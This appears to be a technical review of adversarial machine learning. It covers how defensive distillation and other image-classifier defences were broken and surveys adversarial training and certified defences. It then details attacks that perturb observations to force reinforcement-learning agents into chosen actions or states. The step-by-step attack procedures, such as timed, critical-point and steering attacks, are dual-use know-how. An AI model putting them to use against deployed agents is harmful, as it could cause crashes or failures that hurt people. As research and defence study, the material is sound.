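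Distillation originally meant training a small network to match a large network's output probabilities, which carry more information than plain labels. For a badly written 7, the large network might give 7 a probability of 0.6 and 1 a probability of 0.4, which shows that this 7 looks like a 1. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) kept both networks the same size and used distillation as a defence. They expected a network trained on these probabilities to react less to small changes in its input.

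The method relies on a temperature $T$, which divides the logits before the softmax:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $T = 100$ they give 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
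2. Run this network on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with JSMA, their $L_0$ attack. They took 100 images from each dataset, aimed at all nine wrong labels for each image, and changed at most 112 inputs. At $T = 100$, distillation reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. A year later, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped FGSM.

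### Why the older attacks failed

Papernot and colleagues showed that a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input if the logits stay the same. They assumed that the network would keep this low sensitivity once the temperature returned to 1. But to give confident answers at $T = 100$, the network has to learn logits about 100 times larger, which cancels out the division by $T$. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the sum of the logits' absolute values (their $L_1$ norm) averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at $T = 100$.

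When the temperature returns to 1, these large logits are no longer divided before the softmax. A class whose logit is 120 below the highest then has a probability of about $10^{-52}$. The 32-bit numbers that neural networks normally use cannot represent anything between zero and about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds this probability to zero. The gradients of the probabilities also round to zero, so an attack that follows them has no direction to move in. Papernot and colleagues had found that the average gradient on CIFAR-10 was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of 10,000 test images at $T = 100$, compared with 8 without distillation. They took this as evidence that the network had become smoother, but making the logits larger does not by itself move the boundaries between classes.

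L-BFGS and DeepFool fail on distilled networks because of the zero gradients. JSMA failed for the same reason in the original test, because Papernot and colleagues applied it to the probabilities. It also fails when applied to the logits, but the reason is less clear. Carlini and Wagner argue that JSMA is weakened by giving every class equal weight, and that larger logits make this worse. But multiplying all the logits by the same number wouldn't change which pixels JSMA picks, so distillation must also change the logits in some other way.

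### How logit-based attacks broke distillation

Carlini and Wagner first showed that a small repair to JSMA let it defeat defensive distillation. They divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax, so that the gradients no longer vanished, and slightly changed the rule for choosing pixels. On an MNIST network distilled at $T = 100$, the repaired attack reached its target 96.4% of the time and changed about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They warn that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

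The C&W attack avoids the rounding problem because its margin loss uses the logits directly. It succeeded every time on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, in all three norms. The table compares the mean distances for a random target on distilled and ordinary networks.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
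| $L_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Distillation raised the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances on CIFAR-10 by about 80%, so Carlini and Wagner understate its effect there when they conclude that it adds almost no value. Even so, the increased $L_\infty$ distance of 0.023 is only about six brightness levels out of 256.

They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. With the $L_2$ attack, however, the correlation between temperature and mean distance was −0.05, so a higher temperature did not make the network harder to fool. In *Improving Defensive Distillation using Teacher Assistant*, Mandal and Guo (2023) ran the same three attacks on both datasets at temperatures up to 40 and found instead that robustness generally increased with temperature.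 Their $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ attacks ran for only 1,000 steps, and a weak search can make a network look more robust than it is. This wouldn't explain their $L_2$ results, which came from 10,000 steps. They still concede that distillation mostly provides no substantial defence against modern attacks.

An attacker can also break distillation without the distilled network's gradients, by transferring adversarial examples from another network. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an undefended MNIST network and tested them on one distilled at $T = 100$. All of them transferred once the confidence parameter $\kappa$ reached 40, whereas 20 had been enough between two undefended networks. Carlini and Wagner recommend this test for any new defence, since it works even when the defence blocks gradients completely.

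Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could evade the defence and proposed a modified version. *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that distillation made text classifiers only slightly more robust, possibly because the attack uses gradients only to rank words by importance, so the gradients' exact size matters little.

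### Whether simple targeted attacks also work

The C&W attack may have been more sophisticated than necessary. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, argue that even the targeted form of FGSM gets past distillation. Their argument starts from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial Z_i} = F_i - y_i$$

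Here $y_i$ is 1 for the label used in the loss and 0 for every other class. As with any very confident network, the gradient vanishes when the loss uses the correct label. When the loss uses the target label, the difference is about −1 for the target and +1 for the original class, so a targeted attack still has a strong gradient.

Suppose distillation made the logits in the three-class example 150 times larger, raising their magnitudes to give 420, 300 and −120. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probabilities would round to 1, 0 and 0, and untargeted FGSM would leave the input unchanged. A targeted step towards B would still lower $x_1$ and raise $x_2$, and it would succeed with any $\epsilon$ above 0.1, as it does without distillation.

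Experiments support this. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) had already tested networks distilled at $T = 50$ on three datasets of digits and letters. On two of the three, untargeted FGSM usually left the images unchanged because the gradients had vanished. With targeted FGSM, the gradients no longer vanished, and the distilled networks were as vulnerable as the others. However, Ross and Doshi-Velez measured only how often the networks were wrong, not how often they gave the target label. Katzir and Elovici found the same pattern on a network that distinguished two MNIST digits, distilled at $T = 30$.

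Carlini and Wagner seem to contradict these findings, because they define FGSM in its targeted form and report that it fails on distilled networks. The difference may come from how the software computes the loss. If it computes the target's probability first, that probability rounds to zero and the gradient is lost, whereas computing the loss directly from the logits keeps the gradient. Carlini and Wagner also report, but could not explain, that FGSM still fails if the attacker divides the logits by $T$, which should remove the rounding problem.

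The evidence therefore supports the claim that simple targeted attacks can get past distillation, at least when the attacker computes the loss carefully. Katzir and Elovici overstate distillation's protection when they call it highly effective against untargeted attacks, because an attacker who wants any wrong label can run a targeted attack. Their experiment had only two classes, so exact arithmetic would give the same FGSM step for both kinds of attack, and the difference they found must come from rounding. They also found that training a single network at a high temperature protected it as well as the full two-network procedure, which suggests that the apparent robustness came from the large logits and that the soft labels contributed little.

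Their broader claim is that no defence can block targeted attacks without destroying the network's ability to learn, because these attacks use the same gradients as training. This does not follow, because a gradient gives an attacker a direction to move in, but the nearest decision boundary in that direction may be farther away than the attack budget allows. Adversarial training produces networks that learn well and resist many attacks within a fixed budget.

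### Hidden gradients in other defences

Defensive distillation is one case of a common problem. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified three ways in which defences hide gradients, and a way around each:

- The defence includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values to a few levels. The attacker runs this step normally but replaces it with a similar smooth function when computing gradients. If the step changes the image only slightly, the attacker can compute gradients as if it weren't there.
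- The defence makes random changes to the image or the network, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. The attacker averages the gradients from many runs.
- The defence puts the image through a long chain of computation, which makes the gradients vanish or explode. The attacker describes the image with new variables that make the chain unnecessary.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks but had no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Four of the defences were claimed to protect CIFAR-10 networks against $L_\infty$ perturbations of 0.031 (about 8 brightness levels), but the new attacks cut accuracy to between 0% and 9%. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues kept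 47% accuracy against perturbations of the same size and showed no sign of hidden gradients.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs that a defence may be hiding gradients:

- A single-step attack works better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
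- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

Distillation shows the second sign, since adversarial examples from another network succeed where untargeted FGSM fails. Researchers began to treat a defence without these signs as safe, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list of signs might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the list is not a conclusive test. They focus on defences that add random noise to the network.

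### Attacks designed for a particular defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how a specific defence works and designs the attack against it. By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack. Even so, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 recent defences they chose from three leading conferences. Most of the defended networks were no more accurate under attack than undefended ones.

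Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. The original researchers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had optimised a loss that did not match the attacker's goal, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed.

One of the 13 defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the input then make the output jump, which makes the gradients useless, as the designers intended. An attacker can instead use a black-box attack, which does not need those gradients and can sometimes optimise a loss that is hard to differentiate.

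Targeted attacks were useful for breaking defences that detect and reject adversarial examples. The attacker picks an ordinary image from another class and changes the image being attacked until its values at some inner layer of the network match those of the chosen image. A detector that relies on these values is then unlikely to reject it. In other cases, a targeted loss was easier to write down than an untargeted one.

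Tramèr and colleagues found that combining a new defence with adversarial training often made a network less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training is too weak to find adversarial examples reliably, the network does not learn to resist stronger attacks.

No single attack would have broken all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be fully automated. A good score against a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, to show that a defence is robust.

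### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a network learn from adversarial examples. In the version by Mądry and colleagues, the training algorithm looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is an untargeted attack, which finds the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for the correct label. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which minimizes the average of this loss over the training images. In practice, the algorithm runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights to classify the altered images correctly. With ten attack steps, each update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

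Adversarial training moves the boundaries between classes away from the training images, whereas distillation mostly changes the size of the logits. The attack used in training finds only an approximate maximum of the loss, so a stronger attack may still succeed.

Robustness has improved considerably since 2017. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the original network of Mądry and colleagues classifies about 44% of images correctly under strong attack. RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, lists 59.53% for a 2019 model by Carmon and colleagues. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from the leaderboard and reports a best result of 75.28%. That model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, so the attacks still succeed on about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. On ImageNet, with a smaller $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255,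 the best model scores 62.12% under attack and 78.80% on unaltered images.

These were the best figures in July 2026, but none of the CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison dates from after 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) names a different CIFAR-10 leader, a network with the same basic design.

Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel measured this cost by comparing each model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design:

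| Dataset and budget | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean accuracy on unaltered images | Mean loss from adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 53.4% | 87.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 76.4% | 91.8% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 32.1% | 66.6% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 46.7% | 73.1% | 8.5 points |

The ImageNet comparison is the most reliable, because Bunzel found accuracy figures for exactly the same designs. On the other datasets, more than half of the comparisons used a related design. When Bunzel left those comparisons out, the accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 fell to 14 points. The loss is probably larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 because the 100 classes are harder to tell apart, which leaves less room to move the boundaries between them.

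These figures all measure robustness to untargeted attacks, since AutoAttack counts any wrong label as a success. For the best CIFAR-10 model, the same attacks would therefore produce a chosen label on at most 24.7% of images, but the benchmark does not give the actual rate.

Tramèr and colleagues explain that attack papers normally use targeted attacks and defence papers use untargeted ones, because each side reports the result that is harder for it to achieve. The original tests of defensive distillation counted only targeted successes, so even a sound result would not have shown that the network resisted untargeted attacks. Athalye and colleagues still prefer targeted attacks for ImageNet because many of its classes are alike.

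### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a given size limit can change the label. Exact verification is feasible only for very small networks. Randomised smoothing works for large networks because it needs only their predictions. It adds different random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label.

Suppose the noise on each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network gives the winning label to a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, where $p$ is more than one half. Then no perturbation with an $L_2$ length below

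$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the output. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, it gives 2.33, so $R$ is 0.58.

The proof works because a perturbation shifts every noisy copy by the same distance. The winning label loses the most copies when its boundary is flat and the perturbation points straight at it. Even then, the label keeps more than half of the copies until the perturbation reaches length $R$.

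The guarantee covers targeted and untargeted attacks, including those not yet invented. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a large enough $R$. It is a lower bound on robustness, whereas accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound that a better attack could reduce. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable.

Smoothing reduces accuracy because the noise makes images harder to recognise. A larger $\sigma$ can protect against larger perturbations, but it adds more noise. A defender cannot always avoid this by making the network more consistent, because $p$ has to be estimated from a sample, which limits $R$. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is above 0.9999, which allows an $R$ of about $3.8\sigma$. Covering every $L_\infty$ perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an $R$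 of 1.74, so $\sigma$ would have to be at least 0.46, almost half the range from black to white. For 4/255 on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sigma$ would have to be about 1.6, which is enough noise to hide the photograph. Smoothing is therefore much better suited to small $L_2$ budgets than to the usual $L_\infty$ ones.

The certificate also does not cover perturbations outside its budget. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack by Ghiasi and colleagues, which makes changes larger than this budget but still hard to see. The classifier then gives the wrong label, along with a certificate that appears to support it. The proof is still correct, but it applies to the altered image, not the original.

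### Input purification

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation from an image before the classifier processes it. If $g$ is the purifier and $f$ the classifier, the defended system computes $f(g(x))$ for an image $x$. The purifier may smooth the image or replace it with the closest image that a generative model can produce. The defender can keep an existing classifier, but the purifier may also remove details that the classifier needs, which lowers its accuracy on unaltered images.

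A purifier that works well on ordinary images returns something close to its input, which helps the attacker. Athalye and colleagues ran the purifier normally but computed gradients as if it left the image unchanged. Their methods reduced the accuracy of one purification defence on ImageNet to 0% and that of another on CIFAR-10, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031, to 9%. A third defence, which used a generative model to reconstruct MNIST digits, kept 55%. They showed that its underlying principle offered no protection, but the generative model was imperfect, and the attack that was strongest in theory failed in practice.

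Newer purifiers often use diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it over many steps. The randomness and the long chain of computation can both hide gradients, so a fair test has to average over many runs and compute gradients reliably through all the steps. This takes a lot of computation, and a high score against an attack that uses less may only mean that the attack was too weak. Bunzel's comparison covers only adversarially trained models, so it provides no benchmark for purification.

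## Forcing a trained agent to take a chosen action

An attacker who wants an agent to take a particular action can use the C&W attack almost unchanged. With the chosen action $a'$ as the target, the margin loss becomes

$$f(s+\delta) = \max\Big( \max_{a \neq a'} Z(s+\delta)_a - Z(s+\delta)_{a'},\ -\kappa \Big)$$

Here $s$ is the agent's observation and $Z_a$ is the policy network's logit for action $a$. For DQN, the attacker can use the Q-values in place of the logits.

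How large a lead $a'$ needs depends on how the agent picks its actions. DQN takes the action with the highest value, so any lead is enough. An A3C agent usually picks actions at random, according to the probabilities it assigns them. In Pong, which has six actions, $a'$ could lead with a probability barely above one sixth. With $\kappa = 5$, its probability is at least 97%.

### Attacking every step

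In the first experiments on agents, Huang and colleagues used FGSM at every step to make the agent's preferred action less likely, without choosing what the agent did instead. They tested agents trained with DQN, TRPO and A3C on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starting weights, kept up to three of the best, and averaged each agent's score over ten games.

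Changing each number in the input by at most 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. That change is about a quarter of one brightness level, so saving the altered frame as an ordinary image file would round it back to the original. An attacker who could only swap image files would probably need to make larger changes.

Huang and colleagues also tried $L_2$ and $L_1$ budgets. For an input of $d$ numbers, they set these to $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ and $\epsilon d$, the $L_2$ and $L_1$ norms of a perturbation that changes every number by $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the $L_1$ budget is about 28, enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 numbers from black to white. In one Pong frame, the $L_1$ attack added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed. The $L_1$ attack did the most damage for a given $\epsilon$, but the comparison favours it, because every perturbation within the $L_\infty$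 budget is also within the other two.

The attack also worked without access to the victim's network. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations using one agent and tested them on another trained on the same game, with either the same algorithm or a different one. The perturbations did less damage when the algorithms differed than when they matched, and in both cases less than a white-box attack. But in most games they lowered the score significantly even when the algorithms differed, and with the $L_1$ budget they usually did almost as much damage as a white-box attack. These tests measured only the score. Forcing a particular action is harder, as it is with classifiers, because the second agent must make the same mistake as the first.

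Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, independently attacked an A3C agent that played Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect, while FGSM succeeded with far smaller changes. They also point out that Pong's six actions can only move the paddle up, move it down or leave it still. An attack that makes the agent switch from one "up" action to the other therefore doesn't change how the paddle moves.

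### Choosing the moment

Attacking every step is wasteful and easier to detect. The strategically timed attack by Lin and colleagues interferes only when the agent strongly prefers one action to another. It measures this by the gap between the agent's most and least preferred actions:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(s,a) - \min_a \pi(s,a)$$

For DQN, a softmax first turns the Q-values into probabilities. The attack works as follows at each step:

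1. Compute $c(s)$ from the unaltered observation.
2. If $c(s)$ is below a threshold $\beta$, leave the observation alone.
3. Otherwise, run the C&W attack with the least preferred action as the target.

Suppose that as the ball approaches, a Pong agent assigns probabilities of 0.90 to "up", 0.08 to "stay" and 0.02 to "down". The gap between the highest and lowest probabilities is 0.88, which exceeds the threshold $\beta = 0.5$, so the attacker tries to force "down". While the ball is far away, the probabilities might be 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. The gap is then only 0.05, so the attacker waits.

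Lin and colleagues tested the attack on DQN and A3C agents in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Chopper Command. They measured perturbations in $L_\infty$ and stopped the optimiser once the change fell below 0.007, less than two brightness levels. They varied $\beta$ to find the smallest share of steps they could attack while lowering the score as much as an attack on every step did. This share averaged about 25%.

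The threshold controls the number of attacks only indirectly, and for DQN its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Q-values of 2, 1 and 0 give a gap of 0.58. If the game awarded a tenth as many points, those Q-values would be 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the gap would be 0.07. An attacker therefore has to tune $\beta$ for each game.

Lin and colleagues found DQN agents more vulnerable than A3C agents in every game but Pong, and suggested that stronger agents may be more robust. Huang and colleagues also found DQN more vulnerable, but Pong was one of the games where the difference was clearest. Both studies tested few agents per game, so the disagreement may come from differences between individual agents rather than between the algorithms.

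Kos and Song instead timed their attack using the agent's value function, which estimates future reward. They applied FGSM only when this estimate exceeded 1.4, which happened about 120 times per game. Attacking every tenth frame took a similar number of perturbations, about 125, but was much less effective. A high value predicts that the agent will score soon, but its next action may not matter. For example, once the ball has passed the opponent, no action can lose the point.

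### Whether the least preferred action does the most harm

An A3C agent's probabilities show which action it prefers, but they are less informative about how bad the other actions are. Once training has made two actions very unlikely, one may have a probability of 0.001 and the other 0.002 for reasons unrelated to the damage they would do.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) define the worst action $a_w$ as the one with the lowest Q-value. They object that the loss used by Huang and colleagues makes the best action less likely without necessarily making the worst one more likely. Their attack lowers $-\log \pi(a_w \mid s+\delta)$, the cross-entropy loss with the worst action as the target. It computes the gradient once, tries many steps of random length in that direction, and finds the action the agent would take after each.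 It keeps the perturbation whose action has the lowest Q-value in the true state $s$.

In two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, this attack lowered the reward more than the FGSM attack of Huang and colleagues. The improvement may come more from checking the candidates than from the new loss. The cart has only two actions, so making the best one less likely is the same as making the worst one more likely, and both losses have gradients in the same direction. Pattanaik and colleagues also tried random perturbations with the same check, and these beat FGSM too. Random search is feasible here because the observations contain only four numbers for the cart and two for the car. It would be far less effective on the thousands of pixels in an Atari frame.

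An attack timed by the preference gap can also come at the wrong moment. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared this timing method with its own critical point attack in the car-racing simulator TORCS. The gap was large on a straight stretch of road, where the agent was earning a lot of reward but a single wrong turn did little harm. The critical point attack instead concentrated on the approach to a corner, where the car was less stable.

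In the critical point attack, the attacker uses a model of the game to predict the state a few steps ahead, both without interference and after each possible action or short sequence of actions. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the attacker forces those actions with the C&W attack. In TORCS, the difference is how much farther the car ends up from the centre of the road. One forced action was enough to make the car crash or lose control, while the strategically timed attack needed about 80 steps out of 400 for a similar effect. The critical point attack needed two steps in both Pong and Breakout, while the timed attack needed six in Pong and five in Breakout.

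To be this precise, the attacker has to know the task, because each game needs its own measure of damage and an accurate model. In TORCS, the model predicted correctly 81.5% of the time whether an attack would make the car crash. The same researchers also trained a second agent to choose the moment and the action without such a measure. This agent needed three steps in each of the Atari games.

Even accurate Q-values can lead an attacker to choose the wrong action, because they measure how well the agent does if it plays as well as possible afterwards. Suppose a robot loses 5 points by turning left, but only 1 point by turning right, which takes it to the edge of a cliff. If the robot can then walk away safely, turning left has the lower Q-value. But an attacker who can interfere again at the next step would do more damage by forcing a right turn and then a step over the edge.

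Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call attacks that ignore such consequences "myopic". They prove that several common kinds of attack can miss the most harmful perturbations, even with perfect optimisation at each step. They also point out that a false observation affects the game only through the action it causes, so an attacker can first decide how to change the agent's action probabilities (at most 18 in an Atari game) and then search for pixels that produce that change. Their attack, PA-AD, uses reinforcement learning to learn how to change the probabilities.

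### Continuous actions

When a robot's actions are continuous, the attacker can pick a direction of change $\hat{a}$ and maximise

$$\|\pi(s+\delta) - \pi(s)\|_2 + \cos\big(\pi(s+\delta) - \pi(s),\ \hat{a}\big)$$

within the budget. For a robot with two joints, the direction $(-1, 0)$ means less force at the first joint and no change at the second. The first term rewards a large change and the second rewards the right direction. Because the cosine never exceeds 1, while the size of the change can be several times that in a robot with many joints, the formula may prefer a large change in a somewhat wrong direction. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) attributes the formula to an earlier attack, in which an adversary learns which action to aim for and FGSM then finds the perturbation. The paper's own code keeps only the first term when the policy is deterministic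 (always giving the same action for the same observation), so it does not aim in a chosen direction.

Pattanaik and colleagues use the critic of DDPG, an algorithm in which one network outputs the action and another estimates its value. They follow the gradient that lowers this estimate:

$$\nabla_s Q = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial Q}{\partial \pi}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}$$

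Only the second term measures the harm done by changing the action. The first measures how much worse off the robot would be if the false observation were true, but the robot's real position has not changed. The attack can therefore waste part of its budget making the situation look bad. Pattanaik and colleagues reduce this problem by checking each candidate action against the true state, as they do for discrete actions.

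An attacker can also aim for a range of action values. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on agents that controlled simulated robots from camera images. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The attack succeeded at a step if one chosen component of the action, which could range from −1 to 1, fell within an interval of width 0.2.

| Task | Chosen interval | PGD | SEBA |
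|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 0.3 to 0.5 | 60.8% | 96.6% |
| Walker Walk | −0.6 to −0.4 | 37.2% | 91.3% |
| Walker Run | −0.7 to −0.5 | 58.0% | 95.6% |
| Reacher Hard | 0.0 to 0.2 | 46.2% | 93.2% |
| Hopper Stand | 0.6 to 0.8 | 76.6% | 98.8% |

Unlike PGD, which used the victim's gradients, SEBA used only its inputs, actions and rewards. SEBA trains a generator network to produce a perturbation for each image. A second network, the shadow critic, guides the generator by estimating the reward the victim would earn under attack, and a third penalises altered images that look different from clean ones. Training took 800,000 queries to the victim, but the trained generator needs none. Drawing most of the training experience from a learned model of the environment reduced steps in the real environment from 800,000 to 160,000.

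These results show precise control of one component of the action, but not of the whole action, which had up to six components. The comparison also has no baseline for how often the component would have fallen within the interval without an attack. PGD's success rates are surprisingly low for an attack with full access to an undefended network, so a better-tuned version might narrow the difference.

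### Finishing before the next frame

An attacker in a real environment has limited time to compute a perturbation, because the environment can't be paused like a simulator. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, measured how much time an attacker has. Atari games show 60 frames per second, which leaves about 16 milliseconds per frame after the agent has computed its response. FGSM is fast enough, taking 1.3 to 2.1 milliseconds in Pong. The C&W attack may need thousands of gradient computations, and Kos and Song consider such optimisation extremely slow for attacking agents.

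Another problem with FGSM is that it changes all four frames in the agent's stack, three of which the agent has already stored. The attacker would have to rewrite the agent's memory, and someone with that much access could do more damage in simpler ways.

Tekgul and Marchal avoid both problems with a universal perturbation, which the attacker computes in advance and adds to every frame:

1. Record one game played by the victim.
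2. Keep the observations where the softmax of the Q-values varies more than average across actions, since the choice of action probably matters more there.
3. Go through these observations in turn. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change the agent's action, use DeepFool to find the smallest addition that does, and then cut the total back to the budget.
4. Repeat until the perturbation changes the action in 95% of the observations, or until a set number of rounds has passed.

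In Pong, preparing the perturbation took between 11 and 138 seconds on average, depending on the agent and the version of the attack. Adding it to a frame took 0.027 milliseconds. Tekgul and Marchal tested DQN, PPO and A2C (a relative of A3C) on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. With a budget of 0.01 per pixel, the universal perturbations destroyed the performance of every agent except the PPO agent in Freeway. FGSM was still the most effective attack overall, as expected, because it fits each perturbation to the current observation.

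On two simulated walking robots, all the attacks needed a much larger perturbation budget, about 0.2. The attacks lowered the critic's value estimate, which does not necessarily make the policy choose a worse action.

These universal perturbations are untargeted, because DeepFool moves towards whichever other action is closest. An attacker could choose actions at the same speed by preparing one universal perturbation per action and adding whichever is needed, an approach that Tekgul and Marchal credit to Hussenot and colleagues. Kos and Song instead computed an FGSM perturbation every tenth frame and reused it for the frames in between, which worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. Reusing perturbations this way would give a slower attack about ten times as long to finish, although they did not test whether a reused perturbation keeps forcing the same action.

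### Choosing an agent and an action without access to the model

When several agents work as a team, the attacker must also decide which to mislead. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier attack, AMCA, that selects key agents and creates false observations for them. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that AMCA's selection ignores the current state of the game and needs the team's value function, which an outsider would not have.

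Their attack, AdapAM, divides the problem into three parts:

1. A selection policy looks at the state of the game and chooses one agent, and then an action for that agent. It learns by reinforcement learning, with the team's losses as its reward.
2. For each agent, the attacker trains a proxy network to imitate how it responds to observations.
3. The C&W attack finds a perturbation that makes the proxy take the chosen action, and the attacker adds it to the real agent's observation.

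Chen and colleagues tested AdapAM on eight tasks, six of which a team can win or lose. The table gives the team's win rate when the attacker interferes at every step.

| Task | No attack | AdapAM, one agent per step | Random perturbations, all agents | Targeted attack, one fixed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 8 units | 100% | 0% | 6% | 32% |
| StarCraft, 9 units | 100% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
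| StarCraft, 24 units | 100% | 22% | 16% | 43% |
| StarCraft, 27 units | 94% | 28% | 23% | 47% |
| Football, counterattack | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Football, three against one | 100% | 0% | 0% | 21% |

Random perturbations did about as much damage as AdapAM, but they affected every agent and were two to three times as large in $L_\infty$. The main advantage of choosing an agent and an action is therefore that the attacker can interfere less. AdapAM was also the hardest attack for an existing detector to identify, although the detector's F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms) was still about 0.6 or 0.7 out of 1 in most tasks.

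Chen and colleagues write that the C&W attack can mislead the target agent with a 100% success rate, but that rate applies to a network whose gradients the attacker can use, which here is the proxy. The real agent takes the chosen action only if the perturbation transfers, and the reported rewards and win rates don't show how often that happened.

They also describe the setting as strictly black-box, but the attacker can still see the state of the whole game and control an agent's actions during training. An attacker who could only watch the team play would have to learn which actions do the most harm without being able to try them.

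## Steering an agent into a designated state

An attacker who can force one action can also try to force a series of actions that leads the agent to a chosen target state $s_g$. The attack tries to bring the agent from the current state $s_t$ to $s_g$ in $H$ steps. Lin and colleagues call this the enchanting attack and suggest that it could make a self-driving car hit a certain obstacle.

They divided the problem in two. The attacker first plans as if the agent would obey any order, and then uses a perturbation to make it obey the first one. In their Atari experiments, the target is an image of the screen, and each step of the attack goes as follows:

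1. Use a video prediction model to predict the screen that would follow from many possible sequences of $H$ actions.
2. Choose the sequence whose predicted final screen is closest to the target in $L_2$ distance.
3. Run the C&W attack with the first action of that sequence as the target.
4. Show the agent the perturbed observation and let it act.
5. Observe the true new state, discard the rest of the plan and return to step 1.

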